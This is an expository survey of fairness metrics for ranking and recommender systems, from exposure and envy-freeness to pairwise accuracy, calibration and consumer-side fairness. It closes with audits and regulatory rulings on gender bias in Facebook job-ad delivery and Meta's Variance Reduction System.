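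Proportional exposure passes on bias in the scores without magnifying it, so the damage depends on the size of the bias. If the 0.03 gap between the men and women among the six applicants comes entirely from employers' prejudice, the women get 4% less exposure than the men under the proportional rule and 45% less if the site sorts by relevance. If prejudice halves the scores of women who are as relevant as the men, the rule calls for them to get half the men's exposure. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention for everyone, which is parity between individuals, when scores are suspected of bias that can't be corrected. They suggest the same for lists that don't answer a query, such as the candidates in an election.

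Relevance also depends on who judges it. Employers' clicks reflect what is useful to employers. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* points out that job seekers benefit most from exposure to employers who are likely to hire them, and those may not be the employers who click.

### Why proportional?

Biega and colleagues take proportionality from *equity theory* in psychology and economics, which holds that people's rewards should match their contributions. They present it as a normative claim, so no experiment could confirm it. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, ask why exposure should be proportional to merit rather than, say, merit squared, and find no principled justification for either. The choice hardly matters for the six applicants, since squaring raises the men's fair advantage only from 4% to 8%. But for two songs with relevance of 0.9 and 0.3, it changes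 the fair exposure ratio from 3:1 to 9:1.

Proportionality also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Relevance has one if it is defined as the probability that a user finds an item useful. But Singh and Joachims also use news ratings from 1 to 5, which they divide by 5. An article with the worst possible rating then deserves a fifth of the exposure of one with the best rating. If the same readers had rated articles from 0 to 4, it would deserve none. The problem is worse for models that learn from pairs of items, because their scores give only an order. The target that Diaz and colleagues use requires only an order, which is an advantage, but it makes the difficult step deciding which items count as equally relevant.

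### Clicks, and two disputed names

Providers usually want exposure for what it brings them. Singh and Joachims therefore offer a second condition, based on a simple model in which a user clicks on an item if they look at it and find it relevant:

expected clicks = exposure × relevance

The condition requires each group's mean expected clicks to be proportional to its mean relevance. Expected clicks are exposure times relevance, so exposure and clicks generally can't both be proportional to relevance. An item with twice the relevance and twice the exposure gets four times the clicks. Among individuals with nonzero relevance, clicks are proportional to relevance only if everyone gets the same exposure. Singh and Joachims recognize this and doubt that applying the condition to individuals makes sense.

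A ranking can satisfy the exposure condition for groups but violate the click condition. Suppose a site has 50 men and 50 women, with five suitable people in each group. It lists the five suitable men and five unsuitable women, alternating between men and women and tossing a coin to decide which goes first. The groups have equal exposure and equal mean relevance, so the exposure condition holds. But no suitable woman appears, so the women's expected clicks are zero, which violates the click condition. Critics make a similar complaint about demographic parity in lending, since a bank can satisfy it while choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

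Singh and Joachims call the exposure condition "disparate treatment" and the click condition "disparate impact". Their usage resembles that of a medical trial, with showing an item as the treatment and the click as its effect. In US discrimination law, though, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact means that a neutral rule has unequal results. Raj and Ekstrand object that exposure is itself an impact, because providers receive it from the system. They rename the two measures the *exposed utility ratio* and the *realized utility ratio*.

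The new names are better. A site that adjusts its rankings to satisfy the "disparate treatment" condition has to use people's group membership, which is close to the legal meaning of the term. The old names also conflict with other research on ranking. Zehlike and colleagues, for instance, say that the FA\*IR test concerns disparate impact because it ignores merit, while the click condition depends on merit.

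### Impact and envy

Saito and Joachims go further and make impact the thing to divide fairly. They define it as whatever a provider gains from a position, such as bookings or revenue, and in their examples it is the expected number of interested users who see the item. They borrow their main condition from economists' work on fair division. A ranking policy is *envy-free* if no provider would gain from swapping positions with another:

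impact on i from i's positions ≥ impact on i from j's positions, for every i and j

They add that nobody should do worse than under a random shuffle, since those who do have a reason to leave the platform.

Their counterexample has two users and two items. In hiring terms, employer 1 has a 0.8 chance of being interested in candidate A and a 0.3 chance of being interested in candidate B. For employer 2, the chances are 0.5 and 0.4. Each employer sees only the candidate at rank 1. Total relevance is 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so under proportionality A gets 1.3 of the two top places and B gets 0.7. The best way to do this for the employers is to show A to employer 1 every time, and to show employer 2 A in 30% of searches and B in the other 70%.

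| Policy | Impact on A | Impact on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Proportional exposure | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random shuffle | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of impacts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

B has less impact under proportional exposure than under a shuffle, and would have an impact of 0.42 in A's positions. B is shown only to employer 2, who is more likely than employer 1 to be interested, but its total exposure is 0.7, compared with 1.0 under a shuffle. The loss can be much larger. Saito and Joachims construct a market with n users and n items in which the least popular item's impact is at most 4n/(n + 1)² of what a shuffle would give it, or about 4% when n is 100.

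Saito and Joachims choose the policy that maximizes the product of impacts, a quantity called *Nash social welfare*. If anyone's impact is zero, the product is zero, so the policy can't leave anyone out. In the example, it shows A to employer 1 and B to employer 2, and neither A nor B would gain from swapping. When only the top rank counts, the policy is always envy-free and never worse for anyone than a random ranking. For longer lists, they prove that both properties hold approximately if every item has enough close substitutes.

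In the simulations with the strongest popularity bias, about 40% of items had more than 10% less impact under proportional exposure than under a random shuffle. The Nash policy left no item substantially worse off than under a shuffle, but it gave users less utility than proportional exposure did. The Nash policy also did better in tests on real data, but those tests used collections of labelled documents, with documents standing in for users and labels for items, so they provide little evidence about how an actual marketplace would respond.

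The approach is most convincing when providers appeal to different audiences, as A and B do. A single search has only one audience, so envy-freeness requires equal exposure for every applicant with any relevance at all, whether it is 0.01 or 0.82. Saito and Joachims avoid choosing how exposure should depend on merit, but in this case their approach makes exposure independent of merit.

Saito and Joachims also offer an adjustable version, which raises each impact to the power of merit^α before multiplying the impacts together. A larger α favours users, and α = 0 gives the original policy. They prove that at α = 1, if impact means exposure, the matching form of envy-freeness is the same as the proportional rule of Biega and colleagues. In a single search, α = 2 makes exposure proportional to merit squared wherever the ranks allow it. A platform that uses this version therefore still has to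 decide how exposure should depend on merit, the question Saito and Joachims raise about other methods.

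## Calibration, error rates and pairwise accuracy

An auditor can check a bank's credit scores using only the scores, the applicants' groups and who repaid. A recommender also produces scores, often predicted click probabilities, and its logs record who clicked. It would be simpler to test those scores group by group, as one tests a classifier, without using attention curves or target distributions.

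Calibration seems to carry over easily to recommender systems, where users should click 60% of the items with a score of 0.6. Error rates are harder to carry over because they need yes-or-no predictions. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, consider an item with a predicted click probability of 0.6 that the user does click. If a click counts as 1, the prediction was 0.4 too low. But if every rival had scored below 0.6, the item would still have been at the top of the list and its provider would have lost nothing. If ten rivals had scored 0.7 and the screen had room for ten, the user would not have seen the item. A bank sets its cut-off in advance, while an item's cut-off in a recommender depends on its rivals and changes with every request.

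### What accurate scores leave open

Beutel and colleagues propose *pairwise fairness*, which requires that an item a user wants have the same chance of ranking above an unwanted item, whichever group the wanted item comes from. They prove that a model can violate pairwise fairness even if it is calibrated in every group, and that the same is true of a model with equal mean squared error in every group.

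Both proofs use a model that gives each item the average click rate of its group. Suppose users click 60% of the items from group A that they see and 40% of those from group B. The model scores every A item 0.6 and every B item 0.4, so it is perfectly calibrated. The squared errors match as well:

group A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

group B: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24

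The errors match because the two click rates add up to 1. But the model ranks every A item above every B item, so it always orders a pair correctly when the user wants only the A item and incorrectly when the user wants only the B item.

Models more useful than the counterexample, which uses only an item's group, can fail in the same way. For example, a model might give every item a score of 0.8 or 0.2, with both scores calibrated in both groups. If two thirds of A items but only one third of B items score 0.8, the click rates are still 60% for A and 40% for B, and the mean squared error is 0.16 in each group. If we then draw a clicked item from one group and an unclicked item from the other, and break ties with a coin toss, the clicked item ranks first 89% of the time when it comes from A and 67% of the time when it comes from B. The gap comes from the different base rates, which also cause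 the conflict between calibration and equal error rates in lending.

### Pairwise accuracy within and between groups

To measure pairwise fairness, Beutel and colleagues define **pairwise accuracy** for two candidates i and j in the same request:

P(i ranks above j | the user clicks i and not j)

Some researchers calculate pairwise accuracy separately for clicked items from each group. A headline can attract clicks that readers regret, so they compare the groups only on clicks that led to the same amount of later engagement, such as reading time or a purchase.

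A single figure for each group can still hide an important difference. In one example, each group has three items, and the user clicks one of the six.

| | User clicks A1 | User clicks B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A2, A3, B1, **A1**, B2, B3 | A1, A2, A3, **B1**, B2, B3 |
| Accuracy against all rivals | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Accuracy within the group | 0/2 | 2/2 |
| Accuracy between groups | 2/3 | 0/3 |

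The clicked item is fourth in both rankings. In the first, A1 is behind two items from its own group and ahead of two of the three B items. In the second, B1 is ahead of the rest of its group but behind every A item, although the user wanted B1 and none of the A items. Beutel and colleagues consider the second ranking worse because it favours one group regardless of what the user prefers. They therefore also test whether the groups have equal within-group accuracy and equal between-group accuracy.

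Pairwise accuracy does not require assumptions about how attention falls with rank. For lists of equal length, equal pairwise accuracy means that clicked items from both groups have the same average rank. However, the measure weights all mistakes equally, so placing an unwanted item at rank 1 and the wanted one at rank 2 counts as much as the same mistake at ranks 49 and 50, which hardly anyone sees.

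### A test on a live recommender

To avoid the gaps and position bias in ordinary logs, Beutel and colleagues ran an experiment on a small share of requests to a large recommender. For each request, they picked two candidates at random and showed them at ranks 2 and 3, in random order. When the user clicked one, the researchers recorded which one and what the user did next, then checked which of the two the model would have ranked higher.

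The sensitive group in the study made up about 0.2% of all items. The published figures are ratios, so the table gives the percentage by which accuracy for other items exceeded accuracy for this group.

| Advantage of other items | Original model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The gap within groups was partly an effect of group size. Items in the small group resembled one another, which made them harder to rank, and the gap disappeared once the researchers removed the most similar pairs. This did not explain the gap between groups. Even when users wanted an item from the small group, the model tended to rank it below an item from outside the group.

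The team knew the group membership of only a small percentage of items, so they couldn't correct each list as the system served it. Instead, they added a penalty to the training objective for any correlation between the clicked item's group and the model's margin, which is the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's score for each pair in the experiment. They used half of the random pairs to calculate the penalty and the other half to evaluate the model.

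The retrained model ranked the other items less accurately when they competed with items from the small group. Its accuracy on these comparisons fell to about the same level as when the other items competed with one another, which suggests that the original model had been using group differences as a shortcut. Overall engagement didn't change in most of the live tests, though a change affecting 0.2% of items could hardly have moved it much.

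Calibration also got worse after retraining, at least on a rough measure. The model had ranked the small group's items first about as often as users preferred them, but now it ranked them first more often than that. Beutel and colleagues connect this with their first lemma and call it a reasonable trade-off for the time being.

The experiment is good evidence that a working product had a large between-group gap and that training could nearly close it. But it dates from 2019, covers one ranking model chosen at random from several test versions, and relies on the assumption that the earlier retrieval stage was fair. Its percentages provide little evidence about the size of the gap in a current system.

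### Other versions of the error-rate criteria

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, compare pairs across a whole population instead of within a request. The standard measure for this, AUC, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Their **xAUC** draws the two cases from different groups:

xAUC(a, b) = P(a positive from group a scores higher than a negative from group b)

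They trained a model on the COMPAS data, with "did not reoffend within two years" as the positive outcome and violent reoffending as the negative one. The scores were well calibrated in both groups, and the AUC within each group was 0.74 for black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. The company behind COMPAS had used similar within-group comparisons to defend its own score. But in 81% of cross-group comparisons, the model ranked a white defendant who didn't reoffend as safer than a black defendant who did. It ranked a black defendant who didn't reoffend as safer than a white defendant who did only 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Beutel and colleagues' first lemma therefore has practical relevance.

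Kallus and Zhou could bring both figures to about 0.72 by transforming one group's scores, which lowered the overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. But they doubt that adjusting risk scores is the right response, and offer xAUC as a way to diagnose problems. They also point out that when base rates differ, calling the gap unfair assumes that a random innocent person from each group should face the same risk of being misranked. xAUC has a further weakness in recommenders, because it compares a song's score for a jazz fan with another song's score for a metal fan, although those scores are used to rank separate lists.

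At LinkedIn, Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, extended equal opportunity from one cut-off to every possible cut-off:

P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = A) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = B), for every t

One method replaces each item's score with its percentile among its own group's positive cases, so that items that deserve a positive response have the same distribution of scores in both groups. The median positive cases in groups A and B, for example, get the same new score. Equalized odds requires the distributions to match among negative cases as well. To achieve this, the system randomly moves some items between score bands, using probabilities that an optimisation program chooses to change the original scores as little as possible. Both methods correct for position bias.

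The LinkedIn team tested both methods on suggestions of people to connect with, comparing members who used the site often with those who didn't. Under equal opportunity, infrequent members received 5.7% more invitations and accepted 4.9% more. Under equalized odds, the increases were 2.8% and 2.3%. Neither method significantly changed the figures for frequent members. These results suggest that the methods can help one group with little loss to the other, but they measure invitations, not the remaining gap in scores. Infrequent members also aren't a group that discrimination law protects.

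Equal score distributions also don't guarantee equal places. Zhu, Wang and Caverlee (2021), in *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning*, make this objection to earlier score-based metrics, and it applies here too. Suppose three users would each like one item from A and one from B:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the A item | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
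| Score of the B item | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Both groups have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and all six items are relevant, so the condition holds. But A ranks first for two of the three users. Nandy and colleagues assume that equal score distributions imply equal rank distributions, which is true only if the two groups compete against items with similar scores.

Zhu and colleagues measure fairness in the recommended lists themselves. *Ranking-based statistical parity* is top-k parity calculated over all users' lists. *Ranking-based equal opportunity* counts only items the user likes, so it compares groups by recall, the share of liked items that reach the top k. With several groups, unfairness is the standard deviation of the groups' rates divided by their mean.

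On Amazon purchase data, a widely used recommendation method placed 3.9% of the grocery items users would like into their top five recommendations, but only 0.6% of the tools. Popularity explains only part of such differences. Pet products had fewer purchases per item than office products, yet their rate of reaching the top five was higher, at 4.8% against 1.2%. A modified training method cut unfairness by 67% on average over three datasets and the two metrics, and reduced accuracy by about 4%. The groups were film genres, cuisines and product categories, so the results provide little evidence about prejudice against people. Both metrics also ignore the order of items within the top k.

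### One user at a time, or all users together

An average over users can show the opposite of what holds for every individual user. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which orange items rank below blue ones for each user, but the average rank of relevant items is 4.3 for orange and 4.7 for blue, so orange looks better off.

For example, a frequent user might like one blue item, at rank 1, and three orange items, at ranks 2, 3 and 4. A casual user, about whom the system knows less, likes three blue items, at ranks 6, 7 and 8, and one orange item, at rank 9. For each user, the blue items rank above the orange ones. But the average rank is worse for blue (5.5) than for orange (4.5), because three of the four blue items are liked by the casual user, whom the system serves badly.

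Prost and colleagues prove that the aggregate gap in exposure combines the gap within each user's list with two factors that vary by user. The first is *performance*, how well the system ranks relevant items above irrelevant ones for that user. The second is *competition*, the number of relevant items competing for the same few places. A group of items whose fans like many things will get less exposure per relevant item, even if the ranking treats every item on a given list alike.

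The per-user gap is hard to measure because a random experiment like the one at Google usually reveals at most one item that a user wants, so there is nothing from the other group to compare it with. Prost and colleagues reweight the data so that the two groups' relevant items come from a similar mix of users. In 160 simulations, the aggregate gap differed from the true per-user gap by 4.0 percentage points on average, and their estimate differed by 0.9. On a real recommender, the reweighting reversed the finding, because one group's relevant items had less exposure overall but more among users with similar characteristics.

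Whether the aggregate or the per-user figure matters depends on the complaint. If a blue provider earns less because casual users get poor recommendations, the lost income shows only in the aggregate. If the complaint is that the system favors orange items over blue ones, the per-user figure is the relevant evidence, but somebody has to choose which user characteristics to control for. Controlling for how often people visit, for instance, removes the blue provider's loss from the metric. Pairwise accuracy has the same problem because it compares items within a request but then averages over requests, and the users who click on A items may not be the users who click on B items.

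### LinkedIn's defence of predictive parity

Some researchers doubt that a gap in pairwise accuracy is the ranking model's fault. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) argue that a model which allocates scarce opportunities should satisfy predictive parity, meaning that people with the same score have the same outcomes on average in every group. They apply the term to the full range of scores, not just to yes-or-no decisions, so it is close to calibration within groups. They choose it over demographic parity and equalized odds, although LinkedIn researchers had implemented and tested equalized odds three years earlier.

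A recruiter's search might return 80 men and 20 women because only 20% of the qualified people are women. Whether the site should show more women depends on past barriers, the purpose of the product and the risk of side effects. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue, in part, that engineers who train models shouldn't decide this alone. They would have the model treat equally qualified people equally, and address wider equity through the design of the product. LinkedIn could, for example, tell recruiters that women are scarce in their results, suggest broader search terms, or re-rank each page to match the proportions of qualified candidates.

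Their case study is "People Also Viewed", a list of suggested profiles. Women had better outcomes than men with the same score, so the model was underrating them, by 13.3% on LinkedIn's measure. Adding general information about members only reduced the gap to 13.1%, and the best automatic selection of features reduced it to 10.7%. Recalibrating the scores separately by gender eliminated it in offline tests. In a live test, recalibration gave women more visibility, narrowed the gap and raised total actions on profiles by 2%. The team also checked for unwanted attention. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported slightly fewer requests, though they replied to slightly fewer messages.

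Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that predictive parity can preserve the status quo and may harm under-represented groups. If a group has rarely used the site, the model may give its members low scores, and a highly qualified member may never appear. They suggest setting aside perhaps 5% of sessions to show people whose scores are uncertain. If those people do well, their results become training data.

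### Testing the order of a list

Predictive parity still has to be turned into a test for rankings. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, adapt an idea that the economist Gary Becker published in 1957. If a lender sets a higher bar for one group, the members of that group who only just get a loan should repay more often than their counterparts in the other group. In a list, the equivalent test is whether swapping two neighbours would improve the results. For every pair of adjacent ranks and every combination of groups, an unbiased ranking must satisfy:

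average outcome at rank r − average outcome at rank r + 1 ≥ 0

To run this test, an outside auditor needs only ranks, groups and outcomes, with the outcomes adjusted for position bias if rank affects them. Roth and colleagues tried it on an algorithm that LinkedIn used to notify members about jobs. They used the algorithm's scores to rank up to 11 candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs. When a woman was directly above a man, the man had the better average outcome at all ten ranks tested, and the difference was statistically significant at eight of them. When a man was above a woman, the man also did better, as a higher-ranked candidate should. The algorithm was therefore underrating men, which a direct check of its scores confirmed.

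The test can miss a small bias because the higher of two neighbours is often the better candidate, and that advantage can offset a modest penalty against the lower one's group. Roth and colleagues prove that the auditor cannot do better with the same data, because any list that passes could have come from an unbiased method.

An auditor who also has the scores can run a better test. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, describes a test that compares items from different groups with nearly equal scores in the same request. The order of these items is almost arbitrary, so average outcomes should be equal across groups, and a difference in either direction is evidence of bias.

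Pairwise metrics compare candidates within the same request because calibration over all requests can hide a bias. Suppose a hiring site gives women a score of 0.5 in every search. Their true chance of suiting the recruiter is 0.7 in engineering searches and 0.3 in sales searches, and the two kinds are equally common, so the score is calibrated overall. Men have accurate scores of 0.6 in engineering and 0.1 in sales. The women rank below the men in engineering, though accurate scores would put them above. Their inflated score in sales doesn't make up for this, because accurate scores would rank them first there too.

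Korevaar and colleagues found a milder version of this in film ratings. Documentaries received 0.28 stars more than other films with almost the same score for the same user. Recalibrating the scores for documentaries reduced the difference to 0.07 stars. This result counts against the simplest form of LinkedIn's position, which is to check calibration over all requests, but it supports the main idea that items with equal scores should do equally well.

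If that idea is right, a gap in between-group pairwise accuracy is not enough to show that a model is biased. The model with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 has accuracies of 89% and 67%, but each score means the same thing in both groups. Google's original model might have passed too, since it ranked the small group's items first about as often as users preferred them. The retraining would then be a deliberate boost for one group. That boost might be justified, but under LinkedIn's framework it would count as a product decision, not the repair of a faulty model.

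The defence is weaker when the outcome itself is unfair. A model that accurately predicts the choices of prejudiced recruiters satisfies predictive parity and would also pass the outcome test. The framework also relies on someone at the company doing the product work, and a model can pass the test for years while the product team does nothing about the 80 men and 20 women.

A good reason for the gap also doesn't help the provider of an item that a user wanted and never saw. Korevaar and colleagues compare the dispute with the older one over classifiers, in which one side says that calibrated decisions can be badly unfair and the other says that equal error rates can require making decisions known to be worse. They leave it unresolved. As in lending, the conflict disappears if prediction is perfect, and Beutel and colleagues hope that more accurate models will ease it. Both sides can therefore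 support collecting better data about a neglected group's items, but this may take a long time if the system seldom shows those items.

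## Fairness to the people who receive recommendations

When a recommender seldom shows a song, its provider loses plays and some listeners miss music they would have liked. Consumers can have two complaints. One is that the system serves their group less well than others, recommending songs, articles or vacancies that suit them less. The other is *steering*, in which the system directs their group to different and worse options. A job board that shows better-paid vacancies mainly to men steers women, even if they like every vacancy it suggests to them.

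### Differences in service quality

According to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, fairness to users typically concerns differences in how effective their recommendations are. An evaluator scores each user's list, averages the scores within each group, and compares the averages:

gap = |Q(A) − Q(B)|

Q(G) is the average quality of the lists that users in group G receive. A common measure of quality is NDCG, which divides a list's discounted score by that of the best possible list, so a perfect list gets 1. If a reader has two relevant articles, the best list places them at ranks 1 and 2 and has a discounted score of 1.63. Placing them at ranks 1 and 3 gives an NDCG of 0.92, and placing them at ranks 2 and 3 gives 0.69.

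Fairness to the people who receive recommendations is the kind most similar to the error-rate criteria in classification. G is the user's group, and the mistakes are items that the user wanted and didn't get. If the quality measure is recall, the share of wanted items that reach the list, then requiring equal quality across groups is equal opportunity with users in place of loan applicants. This requires no target distribution, because the ideal for every user is a perfect list.

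The parallel is weaker for false positives. Vassøy and Langseth (2023) point out in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* that a loan applicant is happy to be approved even if the bank was wrong to do it. Equal false positive rates therefore divide a benefit among applicants. A listener gains nothing from an unwanted song in the top ten, so equal rates there divide a nuisance.

Vassøy and Langseth add that error rates depend heavily on the fixed length of the list. Suppose one listener would enjoy 2 songs in the catalogue and another would enjoy 40. A perfect list of ten has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100% for the first listener, and a precision of 100% and a recall of 25% for the second. If one group has more listeners with narrow tastes, both precision and recall will differ between the groups even when everyone's list is perfect. NDCG avoids this problem, since both lists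 score 1.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, measured service quality on Amazon data for beauty products, groceries and health products. They compared the most active 5% of users with everyone else, judging activity by the number of interactions, total spending or the highest price paid. All four algorithms they tested gave the active users much better recommendations. They argue that this happens because active users supply more training data, so the model learns mostly from them. Only 21% of the grocery shoppers had ten or more recorded interactions.

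One of their metrics, F1@10, combines precision and recall. A perfect list of ten scores 0.67 for someone with five relevant items but only 0.18 for someone with one, so active users may have had an advantage regardless of the algorithm. But they also scored higher on NDCG, whose maximum doesn't depend on the number of relevant items.

Li, Chen and colleagues re-ranked the lists to limit the difference in quality between more and less active users. Average quality over all users also rose, but that doesn't prove that both groups gained, because the less active group is 19 times as large and dominates the average. The gap also isn't discrimination in the usual sense. Vassøy and Langseth exclude most work on activity levels from their survey and assign it to the older problem of serving users for whom a system has little data.

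### Levelling down

Suppose a music service's lists have an average NDCG of 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women. The service could close the gap by improving the women's lists, or by shuffling the men's lists until their average also fell to 0.6. Both methods reduce the gap to zero, but the second does so by *levelling down*, which means making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off.

When one provider loses a rank, another gains it. But a good list for one listener rarely uses up anything that another listener needs, so narrowing a gap in quality by giving men worse lists would help nobody. An evaluator should therefore report the average quality for each group as well as the gap. A service can also require that no group's quality falls.

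Improving recommendations for one group can sometimes make the other worse off. The two groups usually share a model, and tuning it for one may reduce its accuracy for the other. They may also compete for scarce items. If a job board recommends the same vacancy to 500 people, each has less chance of getting it. Levelling down, by making one group's recommendations worse, could therefore leave more jobs for the other, but that is a poor reason to hide vacancies from people.

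Clicks can hide a difference in quality because users click only on what they see. Suppose a listener would enjoy 20 songs, but the app has shown only 4 of them. The log then contains only 4 liked songs, so a new list with those at the top gets a perfect NDCG, whether or not it includes the other 16. Live click rates can also hide poor quality, since someone given ten mediocre suggestions may play the least bad one.

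Some users leave because a service works poorly for them. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, by Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest (2025), includes self-exclusion and extra effort among the effects of poor service. When the worst-served people in a group leave, they drop out of the average, so the group's measured quality of service can rise. To learn what its logs don't record, a company could show a few items at random or ask users what they looked for and couldn't find.

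### When different lists are a problem

Steering calls for a different metric, because a list can match a user's clicks perfectly and still leave out the best opportunities. The simplest is demographic parity of content, which requires the system to show each type of item c to both groups at the same rate:

P(c shown | G = A) = P(c shown | G = B)

Parity is usually a bad rule for music. If women on an app play more folk and men play more metal, applying parity to every song would push the two groups' lists towards the same mix, which defeats much of the purpose of personalization. But a job board that showed nursing posts to women and engineering posts to men might be breaking the law.

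One reason for the difference is what the items are worth. A song has little value to someone who dislikes it, so taste is a good reason not to recommend it. A job brings income and status, and someone who has never clicked on a vacancy for an electrician may still want to see one. Anyone who doesn't see the vacancy can't apply, and will probably never learn what they missed. Past behaviour is also less reliable evidence of what people want from work, since it partly reflects which jobs were open to them. As Ekstrand and colleagues explain, US anti-discrimination law aims to protect access to benefits such as housing, work, education and financial services.

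Under the principle of *fitness*, goods go to the people who can make the best use of them. This suits music recommendations well. It can justify showing a surgeon's job mainly to surgeons, but it doesn't justify showing a delivery job mainly to men because men click on it more.

An evaluator can allow for legitimate differences by comparing only people with the same relevant characteristics, such as qualifications and location. The result depends on which characteristics count as relevant. If they include past clicks on mechanics' vacancies, a woman who has never seen such a vacancy will count as uninterested, and the system's failure to show her one won't count as unfair. Removing gender from the model's inputs isn't enough to make the system fair. Vassøy and Langseth note that researchers widely reject this approach because other attributes can carry the same information.

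### Job advertisements on Facebook

Facebook's delivery of job advertisements is the main real case. Whenever a user could see an advertisement, Meta, Facebook's owner, runs an auction among the advertisers seeking that user. The highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the advertisement. Suppose a garage bids 100 units for everyone, its quality score is 1, and Meta predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. The total value is 4 for men and 3 for women. If the best rival advertisement is worth 3.5 for both, the garage wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. Its advertisement reaches only men because of a difference of one percentage point in predicted click rates, even though nobody asked for a male audience.

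The campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook without targeting them by gender. Men made up 96% of the audience for the mechanic advertisement and 75% for the pilot advertisement. Women made up 95% of the audience for the nursery nurse advertisement and 77% for the psychologist advertisement. The group later found similar patterns in the Netherlands and five other countries, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

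These figures are strong evidence that delivery was unequal, but weaker evidence of why. Facebook might have been responding to users' qualifications, or rival advertisers might have been paying more to reach women. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to separate these explanations. They advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women. The jobs require similar qualifications. Both ads ran at the same time, for the same audience, with neutral text and images, so competition from other advertisers and the number of men online should have affected them equally.

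On Facebook, the Domino's advertisement reached a significantly higher proportion of men than the Instacart one did. On LinkedIn, there was no significant difference. Facebook's delivery thus reproduced the gender make-up of the two workforces, and qualifications couldn't explain the difference.

The test doesn't rule out a difference in interest, since women may be more likely to click on an Instacart job. Imana and colleagues consider this an inadequate excuse. US law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, but a high predicted click rate is not a qualification. They leave open whether the relevant law applies to the platform or only to the advertiser, who may have asked Facebook to find the people most likely to respond.

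Political advertising is a less clear case than job advertising. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) analyses more than 110,000 advertisements from the 2024 European elections, none of which explicitly targeted a gender. Facebook and Instagram showed populist parties' advertisements to men more than to women, even after the researchers accounted for content, competition and other targeting. The study is observational, and men may simply respond more to these parties. But voters have less chance to compare parties if they see only the ones that people like them tend to prefer.

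### Decisions by regulators

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. The MediaLaws article *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes indirect discrimination as a seemingly neutral practice that disproportionately affects one gender. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, brought the complaint.

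Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, reports in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that Global Witness's audit created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it. US law similarly requires a company to explain a gap in a parity metric. Ekstrand and colleagues note that disproportionate harm to a protected group can start a case there but isn't enough to win it.

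On 10 October 2025, France's independent rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found that Facebook's system treated users differently by gender, and called this indirect sex discrimination (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It recommended changes within three months. Meta disagreed and said it was "assessing its options" (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*).

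In October 2026, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, discussed the Dutch case in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (roughly, "Discrimination in Meta's job-ad algorithm confirmed in the Netherlands"). Bannor said Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. The institute did not find age discrimination, although the campaigners believed their data showed some. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

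### A remedy that reduced reach

Meta already had a system for correcting unequal delivery in the United States. Under a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice over housing advertisements, it built the Variance Reduction System, which raises or lowers bids while an advertisement runs. The target is each group's share of all the advertising impressions (showings) that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. Meta compares this with the group's share of impressions for the advertisement in question:

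variance = ½ × Σ |target share − actual share|, over all groups

If the target audience is 50% men and 50% women and the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 0.1. The settlement applies demographic parity with a tolerance. Of the housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance by gender of no more than 0.1, and 81% must meet the same limit for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and zip codes.

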